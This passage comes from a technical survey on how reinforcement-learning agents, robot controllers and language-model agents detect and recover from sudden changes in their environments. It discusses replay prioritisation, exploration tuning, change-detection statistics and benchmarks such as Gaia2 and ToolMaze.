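| Deadly lava | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |
| Harmless lava | 0.14 million | Never found the new route | 0.08 million |

Both model-based agents recovered from the first two changes in at most about half as many real steps as PPO. But Dreamer needed far more computation than WorldCloner. After the key switch, it made 382 million policy updates, or about 720 for every real step, compared with 1.6 million for WorldCloner. Imagined practice is worth the extra computation when real steps are expensive or dangerous, as on a physical robot, but less so in a fast simulation.

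Dreamer never found the route through the harmless lava, even after 2.5 million steps. According to Balloch, this is because its policy depends completely on its world model. The model still predicted that lava was deadly, so every imagined plan avoided it. The agent therefore collected no experience of harmless lava that could correct the model. PPO and WorldCloner train on real attempts. Small random variations in those attempts eventually led them into the lava, although both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

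These results come from three runs per agent on 8-by-8 grids. WorldCloner's model also had an easier task, because it received a list of objects with their colours and positions, and every action had a predictable effect. Balloch warns that a robot with complicated movements might need an enormous number of rules. Recovery times also depend heavily on the set-up, so they are comparable only within an experiment. PPO took about 0.3 million steps to recover from a key switch in the original NovGrid experiment, 1.5 million in the exploration study and 2.25 million here.

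### Choosing which experience to relearn from

A world model is only useful after a shock if it learns about the new world quickly, and a large replay buffer works against this. In the arena where a ball appeared late, the agent, a version of DreamerV2, saw the ball for tens of thousands of steps but still predicted it badly. Kauvar and colleagues changed how the agent chooses experiences from its buffer. Their method, Curious Replay, gives each stored experience i a priority:

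pᵢ = c βᵛ + (|Lᵢ| + ε)ᵅ

Here v is the number of times the agent has trained on an experience, and Lᵢ is the world model's error on it. The probability of choosing an experience is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. Kauvar and colleagues set c to 10,000 and both β and α to 0.7, while ε is a small constant. The first term starts at 10,000 and falls by 30% each time the agent trains on the experience. After about 20 rounds it is close to zero, and the priority depends mostly on the model's error. New experiences enter the buffer with a priority of 100,000, so the agent usually trains on them soon.

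With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within about 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than before. With only one of the two terms, it took around 200,000 steps. In another test, Kauvar and colleagues restricted how three simulated bodies could move, then lifted the restrictions after 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. These experiments used six or seven seeds, but the differences are large.

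Curious Replay didn't seem to cause forgetting. When a robot's visual background changed and later changed back, the agent with Curious Replay adapted better to the new background than the ordinary agent and did as well on the old one. Emptying the replay buffer after a change removes outdated experience, but in Kauvar and colleagues' tests it made the world model much worse at predicting what it had learned before.

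In 20 unchanging control tasks, Curious Replay lowered DreamerV2's average return from 716 to 644 but made almost no difference to its successor, DreamerV3. Kauvar and colleagues also note that they didn't design it for changed rewards. The error term might be harmful when old and new experience contradict each other. Once the model has learned that the yellow key fails, it would predict an old record of the key working poorly, and that record could get a higher priority. Curious Replay can only reorder experience that the agent already has, so by itself it wouldn't help an agent that never steps into the lava.

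Balloch developed the idea further by training different parts of Dreamer on different data. The part that predicts future reward trains on imagined sequences where its errors are large, while the policy trains on sequences where those errors are small, since bad predictions would mislead it. In tests with five seeds, this agent adapted about 1.5 times faster than ordinary Dreamer when a walking robot's thighs became shorter. On the same test, it was no faster than Curious Replay, but its results varied less between runs.

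### Raising exploration after a change

A more direct remedy is to make the agent explore more when the world changes. Grieco and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with seven joints that had learned to reach target positions. They locked the joint at its base and continued training, either leaving the exploration noise σ unchanged or resetting it to its original value of 1. In simulation, with 30 seeds, the agents with reset noise solved the changed task within 100 rounds of training, or about 10 million steps, and did far better than the others. The reset changed only the noise, so the networks could evidently still learn this task.

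The advantage also appeared on a physical arm. Over 50 target positions, the policy with the reset had an average score of 0.045, while the three policies without it scored about −0.01. But this test used only one trained policy per method, so the difference is statistically significant only across target positions, which is weaker evidence than a difference across training runs.

Exploring at full strength all the time would waste effort while the world is stable. *Tracking Drift* derives how much exploration a change calls for. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. If λ is the weight of this bonus, the upper limit on the loss in each round has the form

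C₁ ξ / λ + C₂ λ

where ξ is how far the best policy has moved, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly and the second is the cost of acting too randomly. The sum is smallest when

λ* = √(C₁ ξ / C₂)

A change four times as large therefore calls for twice as much exploration. The agent can't observe ξ, so the method estimates it from errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. The paper tested the method on 12 tasks, with four learning algorithms and four patterns of change. Compared with the usual ways of setting λ, the method reduced the performance lost to changes and sped up recovery after abrupt ones.

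The rule has two weaknesses for sudden shocks. First, the online version in the paper's proof uses the average estimate since the start of training, so a long calm period delays its response. If the estimate is 0.01 for 1,000 rounds and then jumps to 1, the ideal λ becomes ten times as large, but the average barely moves and the rule raises λ by only 5% in that round. λ rises further if the errors stay large. Second, a new shortcut causes no errors as long as the agent stays on its old route, so nothing would trigger more exploration in the harmless-lava maze, where the agent needs it most.

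### Recovering within a safety limit

More exploration also means more mistakes, which can do harm outside a simulation. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can adapt to damage while respecting a limit on unsafe behaviour. The main example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets the missing leg back. It earns reward for running fast, but exceeding 3.2 metres per second counts as unsafe. The changes are sudden, but the agents know when they happen, so this is easier than adapting to an unannounced shock.

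Because each condition returns later in the sequence, the test also measures forgetting. Some of the agents use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that were important in earlier conditions:

Total loss = loss on the current task + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC combines this penalty with a modified reward that subtracts five times the cost at every step.

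| Agent | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CPO, which restricts each update to keep the expected cost within the limit | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID, which keeps adjusting the penalty for unsafe behaviour | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Forgetting is the share of the reward gained by learning that an agent has lost when a condition returns. PPO recovered the most reward but often broke the speed limit. CPO mostly kept to the limit but forgot more than twice as much as the others. Safe EWC has the best balance in the table, but its violations of the limit varied so much over the five seeds that its advantage over CPO isn't clear. CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO did, so respecting a limit doesn't necessarily cause forgetting.

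A low cost can also mean that the agent is bad at the task. One agent that mixed old experience into PPO's training had a cost of 667, but its reward was 505, which suggests that it was rarely fast enough to break the speed limit. In a similar test with a four-legged robot that lost two legs at a time, Safe EWC again had the lowest cost. Most agents forgot little in that test, but they were still improving when the conditions changed, so they had less performance to lose.

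Coursey and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. CPO's cost jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO and 89% for PPO. The limits in all these tests apply to average cost. Coursey and colleagues point out that some systems, such as rocket engines, have limits that a controller must never break, and the average could be low despite a dangerous period just after a change.

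## Can an agent notice the change and adjust without retraining?

An agent that already has a good response to the new conditions doesn't need to relearn anything, only to work out that the conditions have changed and which response fits them. In the grid with the two keys, the agent has to detect that the lock has changed, identify the blue key as the one that now works, and take it to the door and go on to the goal. It scores zero if it never suspects the lock, if it suspects the lock but searches for a third key, or if it picks up the blue key but gets lost on the way. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone which ability to improve, and better detection won't help an agent that responds badly.

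### How much evidence is enough?

A single surprise doesn't prove that the rules have changed. If the lock has always jammed one time in ten, one failure with the yellow key means little, while three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand sets of three. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, turns this reasoning into a running total. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its update rule as

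ℓ(x) = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

Here f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities (or probability densities) of observation x under the old and new rules. Observations that are more likely under the new rules raise W, and the detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. W is kept at or above zero so that a long calm period can't build up a large negative total that new evidence would first have to cancel. If the yellow key never works after the switch, each failure adds log(1/0.1) = 2.3. The alarm then comes at the third failure with b = 5 and at the fifth with b = 10.

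Most signals are noisier than this. Suppose a sensor reading has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean jumps from 0 to 1. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5, and the readings 0.2, −0.6, 1.7, 0.9 and 1.3 give totals of 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. Each reading adds −0.5 on average before the change and +0.5 after it. The second figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how easily data can distinguish the new distribution from the old one. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial on these methods,

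Average delay ≈ b / D

Average time to a false alarm ≥ eᵇ

The first formula is an approximation that improves as b grows. With a threshold of 5, the delay is about 10 steps and the average time to a false alarm is at least about 148 steps. A threshold of 10 doubles the delay to about 20 steps, but raises the lower bound on the average time to a false alarm to about 22,000 steps. The higher threshold seems better unless the agent may fail during the ten extra steps, as a running robot may by falling.

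Small changes take much longer to detect. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, so a shift a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long, or roughly 1,000 steps with a threshold of 5. Xie and colleagues simulate a single series with such a shift at sample 500. A threshold of 2 detects it 60 samples later, faster than the formula would predict. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. They point out that 60 samples is two months for daily data and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings per second.

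A long test also needs a more cautious detector, since it offers more opportunities for a false alarm. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that, for long runs, the delay any detector can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the run's length. For the one-standard-deviation shift, a run of 50,000 steps and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the bound is roughly 15 steps. An agent can't remove this part of the delay, whatever its design, if the readings are its only evidence.

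### A warehouse that watches its own income

CUSUM in this form requires both f₀ and f₁, and an agent that faces an unannounced change usually knows neither. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, therefore monitor the agent's rewards. The agent first learns a policy with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It then measures the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of its rewards over a calm period. To detect a fall in reward, it updates

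Wₙ = min(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Rₙ − μ₀ + ησ₀)

where Rₙ is the latest reward and η sets how large a fall to tolerate. In calm times the term ησ₀ keeps pulling W back to zero. If the average reward falls by more than ησ₀, W drifts downwards until it passes the threshold.

Their test is a simulated warehouse with room for five items. Each morning the agent decides how many items to order. It pays for orders and for unsold stock, and earns money from sales. On day 1,000, average daily demand drops from 4 items to 1.8. With η = 0.92, an agent that followed its learned policy took 228 days on average to detect the drop. An agent that kept the warehouse full at all times took 96 days. Both had false alarms in about 1% of runs.

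Keeping the warehouse full is expensive, but it lets the agent observe more of the demand. The advantage was larger when demand rose from 2 to 4, with a delay of 19 days instead of 175, because customers turned away after the stock runs out aren't recorded. The policy that earns the most can therefore be poor at detecting change. Chen and colleagues balance earnings and detection by adding a second, lower threshold. The agent follows its learned policy until W passes the lower threshold, then fills the warehouse to gather clearer evidence. It returns to the learned policy if W falls back, and declares a change if W passes the higher threshold. This version earned more after the change than one with a single threshold.

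The detector's settings mattered at least as much as the policy in the first example. Lowering η from 0.92 to 0.7 cut the detection delays from 228 and 96 days to 53 and 26, with about the same rate of false alarms. A developer needs some idea of the size of the coming change to tune η this way. Once the agent detects the change, Chen and colleagues also give it a starting table suited to the new demand, and it relearns from there. The experiment therefore tests detection fairly well but tests identification only partly.

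Monitoring rewards can also miss changes. When lava becomes harmless, an agent that keeps to its old route earns the same rewards as before, so W doesn't change. Monitoring where each action leads would be more informative. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that, for an agent that knows both sets of rules, rewards help detection only if the reward function alone changes. Chen and colleagues use rewards because they don't assume the agent has this knowledge, and because tracking every possible transition soon becomes impractical.

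### Regular checks and dynamic regret

DARLING, the restart method whose random change points appeared earlier, does track every transition, at least in small environments. It wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and works as follows:

1. In most episodes, the learning algorithm runs as usual.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode with random actions. The learning algorithm never trains on the data from these episodes.
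3. For every combination of state, action and time step, DARLING keeps a list of the rewards that followed. For every possible next state, it also keeps a list of ones and zeros that records whether the agent arrived there.
4. A statistical test checks each list for a change in its average. If any list fails the test, DARLING restarts the learning algorithm and empties all the lists.

In the key example, the list for "yellow key on the door, door opens" would change from mostly ones to all zeros. Random actions would also eventually take the agent into the lava, so probing would reveal that the lava is harmless. The drawback is that the agent behaves randomly in some episodes, which could be dangerous for a robot near a staircase.

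Gerogiannis and colleagues measure success by dynamic regret, the return lost compared with the best policy for each period:

Dynamic regret = Σ (Vₜ* − Vₜ), summing over episodes t = 1, …, T

Vₜ* is the expected return of the best policy under the rules of episode t, and Vₜ is the expected return of the agent's policy. Suppose the best route has an expected return of 0.83 both before and after the keys switch. An agent that earns nothing for 50 episodes after the switch and matches the best policy in every other episode has a dynamic regret of 50 × 0.83 = 41.5. The comparison is demanding because the best policy switches keys at exactly the right episode, which no agent could do without notice.

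For an environment with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's dynamic regret grows no faster than

√(S A H³ N T)

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. With the number of changes fixed, four times as many episodes lead to about twice the total loss, so the average loss per episode halves. DARLING doesn't need to know how many changes there will be or when, but the proof makes other assumptions:

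- The numbers of states and actions are finite. A second version handles infinitely many states if rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.
- Random actions reach every state at every time step with at least some minimum probability.
- The changes are far enough apart for the tests to collect enough data before and after each one.
- The underlying learning algorithm is itself close to optimal when the rules stay the same.

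Taken literally, the second assumption fails in any grid with a fixed starting square, because the agent can't be at the door on its first step. Almost all of the experiments violated the assumptions about reachable states and the spacing of changes, so DARLING's good results are evidence of how it performs in practice but don't confirm the theorem.

Detection also probably does not explain all of those results. The recommended share of probing episodes after the (k − 1)th restart is √(kSAH) / (2√T log²T). With natural logarithms, S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps and T = 50,000 episodes, this starts at about one episode in 1,300. In the fastest-changing tests, the rules lasted 76 episodes on average, so an agent in an environment of this size would miss most of the changes. Part of DARLING's lead in those tests may come from a better underlying learning algorithm.

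The main earlier method with the same aim, MASTER, checks for returns lower than its learning algorithm's guarantees allow. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their simplest settings it would need at least 10¹⁹ episodes before it could raise an alarm. Guarantees that hold only for very long runs may therefore be little help in practice. They also found an error in MASTER's proof that they don't think anyone can repair.

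### Adjusting with fixed weights

The warehouse agent and DARLING both relearn after an alarm. A policy can avoid relearning if it was trained under many different conditions and its inputs show which one currently applies. *Reinforcement Learning in Ultracold Atom Experiments* (Reinschmidt, Fortágh and colleagues, 2023) tests such a policy on a real laboratory apparatus. The apparatus uses laser light and a magnetic field to trap a cloud of rubidium atoms and cool it to about a ten-thousandth of a degree above absolute zero. The agent adjusts the laser's detuning, which is the gap between its frequency and the frequency the atoms absorb best. Each attempt lasts 1.5 seconds and has 25 steps, and at each step the agent receives a picture of the glowing atoms. It gets a reward only at the end, for a large and cold cloud.

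In training, the researchers shifted the agent's laser setting by a hidden, random amount at the start of each attempt, so the agent had to use the pictures to find the right setting. The first pictures are blank because the trap is still empty. The trained agent jumps between several settings until atoms appear, then corrects for the shift.

The shift stayed constant throughout each training attempt, so the agent had never seen it change partway through. In the test, the researchers suddenly changed it at step 15 by 0.82 linewidths, the natural unit for this transition. That is about a tenth of the range the agent could set. The agent corrected its setting after one step, based on a single picture. Its final reward was still lower than without the shock, partly because the wrong setting had briefly driven atoms out of the trap before the agent had any evidence of the change.

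Another agent, trained without the random shifts, learned a good sequence of settings but replayed it when the researchers shifted the laser, even though the pictures showed that something was wrong. Both agents had the information they needed, but only the first had learned to respond to the pictures, because its training made them useful. The test used a kind of change that the first agent had seen in training, but at a new time, so it provides little evidence of how that agent would handle a different problem, such as a blocked camera.

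One picture was enough here because it shows the effect of the current setting directly. When the evidence is spread over many steps, a policy needs memory, such as the record of past events that in-context reinforcement learning uses. Run and Ding argue that training should include records in which once-useful evidence becomes wrong. If each training record comes from one unchanging task, the policy learns that older evidence is always reliable.

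### Is it adaptation or ordinary robustness?

An agent can score well after a shock without using its memory if its old policy also suits the new environment. Run and Ding propose testing the same fixed agent in the same situation after a change, but with different records in its memory. The scores below are invented to show how this test would work in the two-key grid.

| What the agent's record contains | Score after the switch |
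|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| Only events since the switch | 0.80 |
| The same events, plus earlier successes with the yellow key | 0.50 |

The rise from 0.05 to 0.80 shows that the agent adapts by using recent experience. If it had already scored 0.80 with an empty record, its success would be robustness. The fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is what Run and Ding call stale-context sensitivity:

Sensitivity = J(valid record) − J(valid record plus outdated record)

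where J is the expected return. The two records must differ only in the outdated part. Adding it makes the record longer, so the tester should fill the same space in the other record with neutral material. The outdated part should also be persuasive, such as a run with a very high return under the old rules, because weak evidence is too easy to ignore.

Like the notifications in NS-Gym, these comparisons help testers identify where an agent fails. If an agent does well only when the tester removes everything from before the change, it has trouble detecting the change or choosing which memories to trust. The tester can also lengthen the record of the old environment while keeping the new evidence the same. If recovery then takes longer, the old evidence is outweighing the new.

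The tester should also bring the old rules back, to catch an agent that relies only on its last few steps. These are proposals for how to run tests, not results. Run and Ding note that many studies report only average returns or success on unfamiliar tasks, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Motors that suddenly reverse

Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, measured identification and action separately. They used a version of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in which three of the six motors do the opposite of what the agent commands. Each of four modes reverses a different set of motors. The mode changes every 250 steps without notice while the robot keeps running, so each 1,000-step episode contains three shocks.

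BAPR handles them with fixed weights:

1. A single policy chooses each action as if the robot were always in the same reference mode.
2. BAPR changes the sign of the commands to suit the mode that it currently considers most likely.
3. After the robot moves, five neural networks estimate from its movement which signals the motors received.
4. BAPR compares this estimate with the signals that each mode would have produced, then updates the probability of each mode before the next action.

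The comparison used ten training seeds, and each competing algorithm received the same 8.4 million steps of policy training as BAPR. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, had to find one policy for all four modes. ESCP infers the current conditions from its last 16 steps.

| Agent | Average return with switches |
|---|---|
| BAPR's policy, told the true mode | 3,422 |
| BAPR | 3,297 |
| RE-SAC-0, a variant of SAC with five value estimators | 2,360 |
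| SAC | 2,287 |
| ESCP | 2,046 |
| BAPR's policy, with no correction | 340 |

The first and last rows show that the shocks require a response, since the policy is almost useless without correction, and that imperfect identification lowers BAPR's return only slightly here, since knowing the true mode would add only 125 points. BAPR first identified the right mode a median of three steps after a switch, and it had the right mode 98.55% of the time overall.

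That accuracy is high partly because the mode changes only every 250 steps. An error rate of 1.45% is about 3.6 wrong steps between changes. If the mode changed every 25 steps and BAPR made the same number of errors per switch, its accuracy would fall to about 85%. Over the first eight steps after a switch, BAPR used the wrong mode 47% of the time.

Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had registered a stricter standard for success, which required BAPR to beat each competitor in at least eight of the ten seeds. BAPR failed because it beat SAC in only seven, although its average advantage over SAC was clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 392 to 1,628 points. In the other three seeds, BAPR's policy would have earned a return between 2% below and 4% above SAC's even if given the true mode, so the main weakness in those runs was the policy and not the detector.

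BAPR also had much more information than its competitors. It started with the four possible modes and the correction for each. Its estimator was trained on 178,000 examples labelled with the true mode, which are not counted in the 8.4 million steps. The test therefore measures how well BAPR recognises a known fault, and the method could fail on a fifth pattern of reversed motors.

A second experiment compared two ways of using the same information. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two motors, Zhang and colleagues gave a SAC policy the mode probabilities and let it learn how to use them. That policy scored −14.4, while BAPR's direct correction scored −6.8 (closer to zero is better). BAPR scored better in all five seeds. A similar comparison on HalfCheetah was inconclusive.

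In the Reacher test, combining evidence over many steps raised BAPR's identification accuracy from 51% to 81% compared with using only the latest step, but the return was no better. One likely reason is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong sign does almost no harm on a motor that is barely moving, but can do a lot on one at full power.

Delay reduced returns more on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues tested nine of the existing policies with three other estimators, which were trained in a different way. The estimators took six or seven steps to find the right mode, and after 6% to 8% of the switches they never found it. Returns fell to between 2,703 and 2,773, compared with 3,298 for the same policies with the true mode. When the mode stayed the same throughout an episode, using the estimators reduced returns by less than 2%, so a test without switches would have missed most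 of the loss.

### Tests that ended before the shock

Zhang and colleagues also tried to extend the method to four other simulated robots, but none produced a valid test. With the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, every episode ended before the first switch. The agents never experienced a shock, so a low score in these runs does not measure adaptation, although a tester who looked only at average returns could easily have reported it as a failure to adapt.

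In Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy given the true mode scored 4,511 and SAC scored 2,589. But the researchers had required that no episode end early, and only one of the three seeds met this condition. In Swimmer, every episode ran to the end, but the policy given the true mode scored 50 and SAC scored 55. The researchers didn't build a detector for Swimmer because even a perfect one would not have helped.

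These checks take little work compared with a full experiment. Telling the agent about the change first shows whether detecting it could help, and counting the episodes that reach the change point shows whether the agent was actually tested on the change.

### Legged robots with sudden damage

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests a policy for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, when one joint suddenly loses all power while the robot is moving. No sensor reports the fault, so the policy has to infer it from the robot's movements. The policy was trained with such failures in simulation, and it can change the timing of its steps and keep using the damaged leg. The tests on uneven ground were in simulation, and the physical robot was tested on flat ground, where a stumble is easier to recover from.

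Another approach is to train a separate policy for each kind of damage. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers normal walking and the loss of the left front leg, the left hind leg or both hind legs, and compares its specialised policies with a single PPO policy. It makes sense to use separate policies because a robot without working hind legs has to drag its body, which has little in common with a trot. As with BAPR, though, someone has to list the faults in advance.

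*LocoFormer* (2025) relies less on such a list. Its single policy has a long memory and can control many kinds of robot, including ones that were not in its training. When the researchers locked the wheels of a two-legged robot as it rolled, the robot switched to walking. Another robot, whose lower legs they had cut off, at first only stepped in place. After seven or eight seconds it began to swing its thighs widely and could move again, with no change to the policy's weights. If a robot falls too quickly for the policy to learn anything in one attempt, the policy can carry its memory over to the next. These are demonstrations on individual robots, so they are better evidence that such recoveries are possible than that they are reliable.

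A robot can also search for a suitable gait after it is damaged. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) gives the robot a collection of gaits and a profile of how well each one keeps working over time. After the damage, the robot uses the profiles to choose a promising gait, tries it briefly and updates its estimates. Across 108 simulated tasks, the method led to a better final gait for each kind of damage tested: amputated legs, broken lower legs and locked joints.

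Nobody resets the robot between trials, so each gait starts with the position and speed the robot had when the last one ended. A gait may look bad only because the robot was already stumbling. The study therefore scores the final gait separately from the recovery as a whole, since a robot can find a good gait after a slow or rough search.

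## Do the same tests apply to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A language-model agent carries out a task by generating text, including commands to software tools. It might search a mailbox, edit a file or book a taxi, and it reads the result of each command before choosing the next. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the agent completed a task and rewards it for success. The weights usually stay fixed once people start using the agent, so it can adjust only through what it has read so far, much as some of the robots with fixed weights did through memory. Shock tests therefore also apply to these agents, but testers control less of the experiment, and a completed task isn't always a good result.

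### Shocks in apps and files

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone as a Markov decision process. The state includes the contents of every app, the clock and the notifications, and the actions are the tools the apps provide. The user and everyone who sends messages are also part of the environment.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeave*, give such an agent the same kind of policy as a control agent with a record of past events, except that the record also includes the user's instruction. DynaWeave is a method for adding outside events to existing tasks, such as these:

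- The agent confirms that a hotel room is free, but someone else books it first.
- A tool stops working.
- The user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00 after the agent has started to arrange it.
- A typhoon warning appears for the destination of a flight the agent is about to book.

The new meeting time is a reward shock, because a booking at 15:30 no longer counts as success. The lost room and the broken tool change what the agent's commands can achieve. A changed data format is closer to a faulty sensor. If a tool switches its prices from pounds to pence, every price looks a hundred times too high.

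Yang and colleagues trigger an event after a particular action, at a set time on a simulated clock, or at random. With an action trigger, the tester can reserve a room just after the agent has checked its availability, so the agent's information is certain to be out of date. In their strictest check, a solution to the original task must fail on the altered task, and an adapted solution must succeed. This confirms that the change matters and that the task is still possible.

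### Gaia2's changing smartphone

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps and 101 tools. In the 160 scenarios that test adaptability, the agent does part of a task and reports to the user, and then its actions lead to a new event. For example, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend Kaida, and must update the plan if Kaida suggests a different property or time. Other events are distractions.

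The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each agent completed. Froger and colleagues tested the first two models, and Yang and colleagues published the other results in October 2026.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 37.6 |
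| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 96.2 | 46.9 | 55.0 | 4.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 92.8 | 40.6 | 45.9 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 1.2 | 50.5 |

Froger and colleagues report an overall score of 42.1 for GPT-5, but that score covers two more groups of scenarios, so it isn't comparable with the averages here. Newer models have come out since and probably do better.

GPT-5.5 completed 79% of the execution scenarios, which require a long series of actions, and 55% of the adaptability scenarios. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a change. The adaptability scenarios are also mild as shocks. The user tells the agent in advance that Kaida may suggest something else and what the agent may do in that case. The phone also notifies the agent of new messages by default, so an agent can do well by following a conditional instruction.

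Some agents never reach the change. In Froger and colleagues' scenarios, a program checks the agent's work at the end of each turn, and the next event occurs only if that work was correct. An agent that books the wrong viewing fails before Kaida replies. Reports should therefore give the share of agents that reached the event alongside the score, as with the simulated robots that fell before their motors reversed.

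The checking program compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of required actions. An agent fails if it puts an appointment on the wrong day, even if it then corrects the date. This rule is sensible for sending money or private messages, but because of it, the score can't measure recovery from mistakes.

The agent can also adapt correctly but too late, because the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed none of the scenarios with deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time it spent generating text, it completed 34.4% of them.

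### How much does noise cost?

Gaia2's noise scenarios come closer to a controlled comparison. Froger and colleagues added random tool failures, altered tool commands and irrelevant events such as spam to 160 existing scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of the scenarios without noise, 35.0% at a low level of noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest.

The damage at the highest level is clear, but the drop at the default level is less certain. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 160, which suggests a single run at each level. The measured drop at the default level is about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 5 points if the runs are independent. The same model scored 27.7% at the default level in the main experiment, which used three runs, and using that score instead would roughly halve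 the drop.

If the tools fail with the same probability throughout, this part of the benchmark is also closer to a static perturbation test than to a shock test.

### Failures with and without an error message

ToolMaze, a 2026 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, has a clearer design. The tester makes a tool fail during the task, either temporarily or permanently. The tool returns an error message in some versions, while in others it returns corrupted data with no warning. Yang and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent:

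| Model | No failure | Error message, temporary | Error message, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 26.8 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

A temporary failure with an error message lowered GPT-5.5's score by less than 3 points, since the agent can try again. Temporary corruption without a message lowered it by 53 points, more than a permanent failure with an error message did. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in noticing that something is wrong. The loss from permanent failures is harder to interpret, because it depends on how well any agent could do without the broken tool.

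Agents do better in some other tests. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on GAIA* compares agents' accuracy with and without disturbances on GAIA, the predecessor of Gaia2. One agent with 71.5% accuracy scored 1.00 for robustness to faults and to structural changes, but 0.89 when testers reworded the prompts. An agent that seems almost unaffected by faults in one benchmark could therefore do badly in another that corrupts data silently.

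### What testers can't hold constant

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can diverge long before the shock. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a small model answered 41.6% of GAIA's questions correctly in an average run, but answered 71.8% correctly at least once in eight runs. A single failure after a shock is therefore weak evidence that the shock caused it. The control runs described earlier rely on matching seeds, which is often impossible with a commercial model. A tester can still save the state of the conversation and the apps, then run many continuations from it with the shock and many without. The software behind Gaia2 already lets developers return to an earlier event and replay a scenario from there.

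Testers also rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. A tool failure that is new within the test may have occurred in thousands of training tasks, so nobody outside the developer can confirm that the model has never encountered it. Benchmarks can also enter the training data. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2 to supply rewards for reinforcement learning as well as scores, and a later model trained on similar scenarios might score higher without becoming better at handling other changes.

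Error messages cause a different problem because the agent can read them. If a tool returns an error stating that the field "date" is now called "start_date", the agent only has to follow the correction, whereas the grid agent with the wrong key had to infer the change from a door that stayed shut. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of events: loud events, where the agent is notified; silent events, which it has to discover with its tools; and partial events, where only some of the change is revealed. Running the same shock in all three forms would serve the same purpose as the optional notifications in NS-Gym.

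### Evidence about reinforcement learning itself

The scores so far are for language models in general. Many of these models have had some reinforcement learning, but comparing commercial models can't isolate its effect, because they also differ in size, data and other training. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative.

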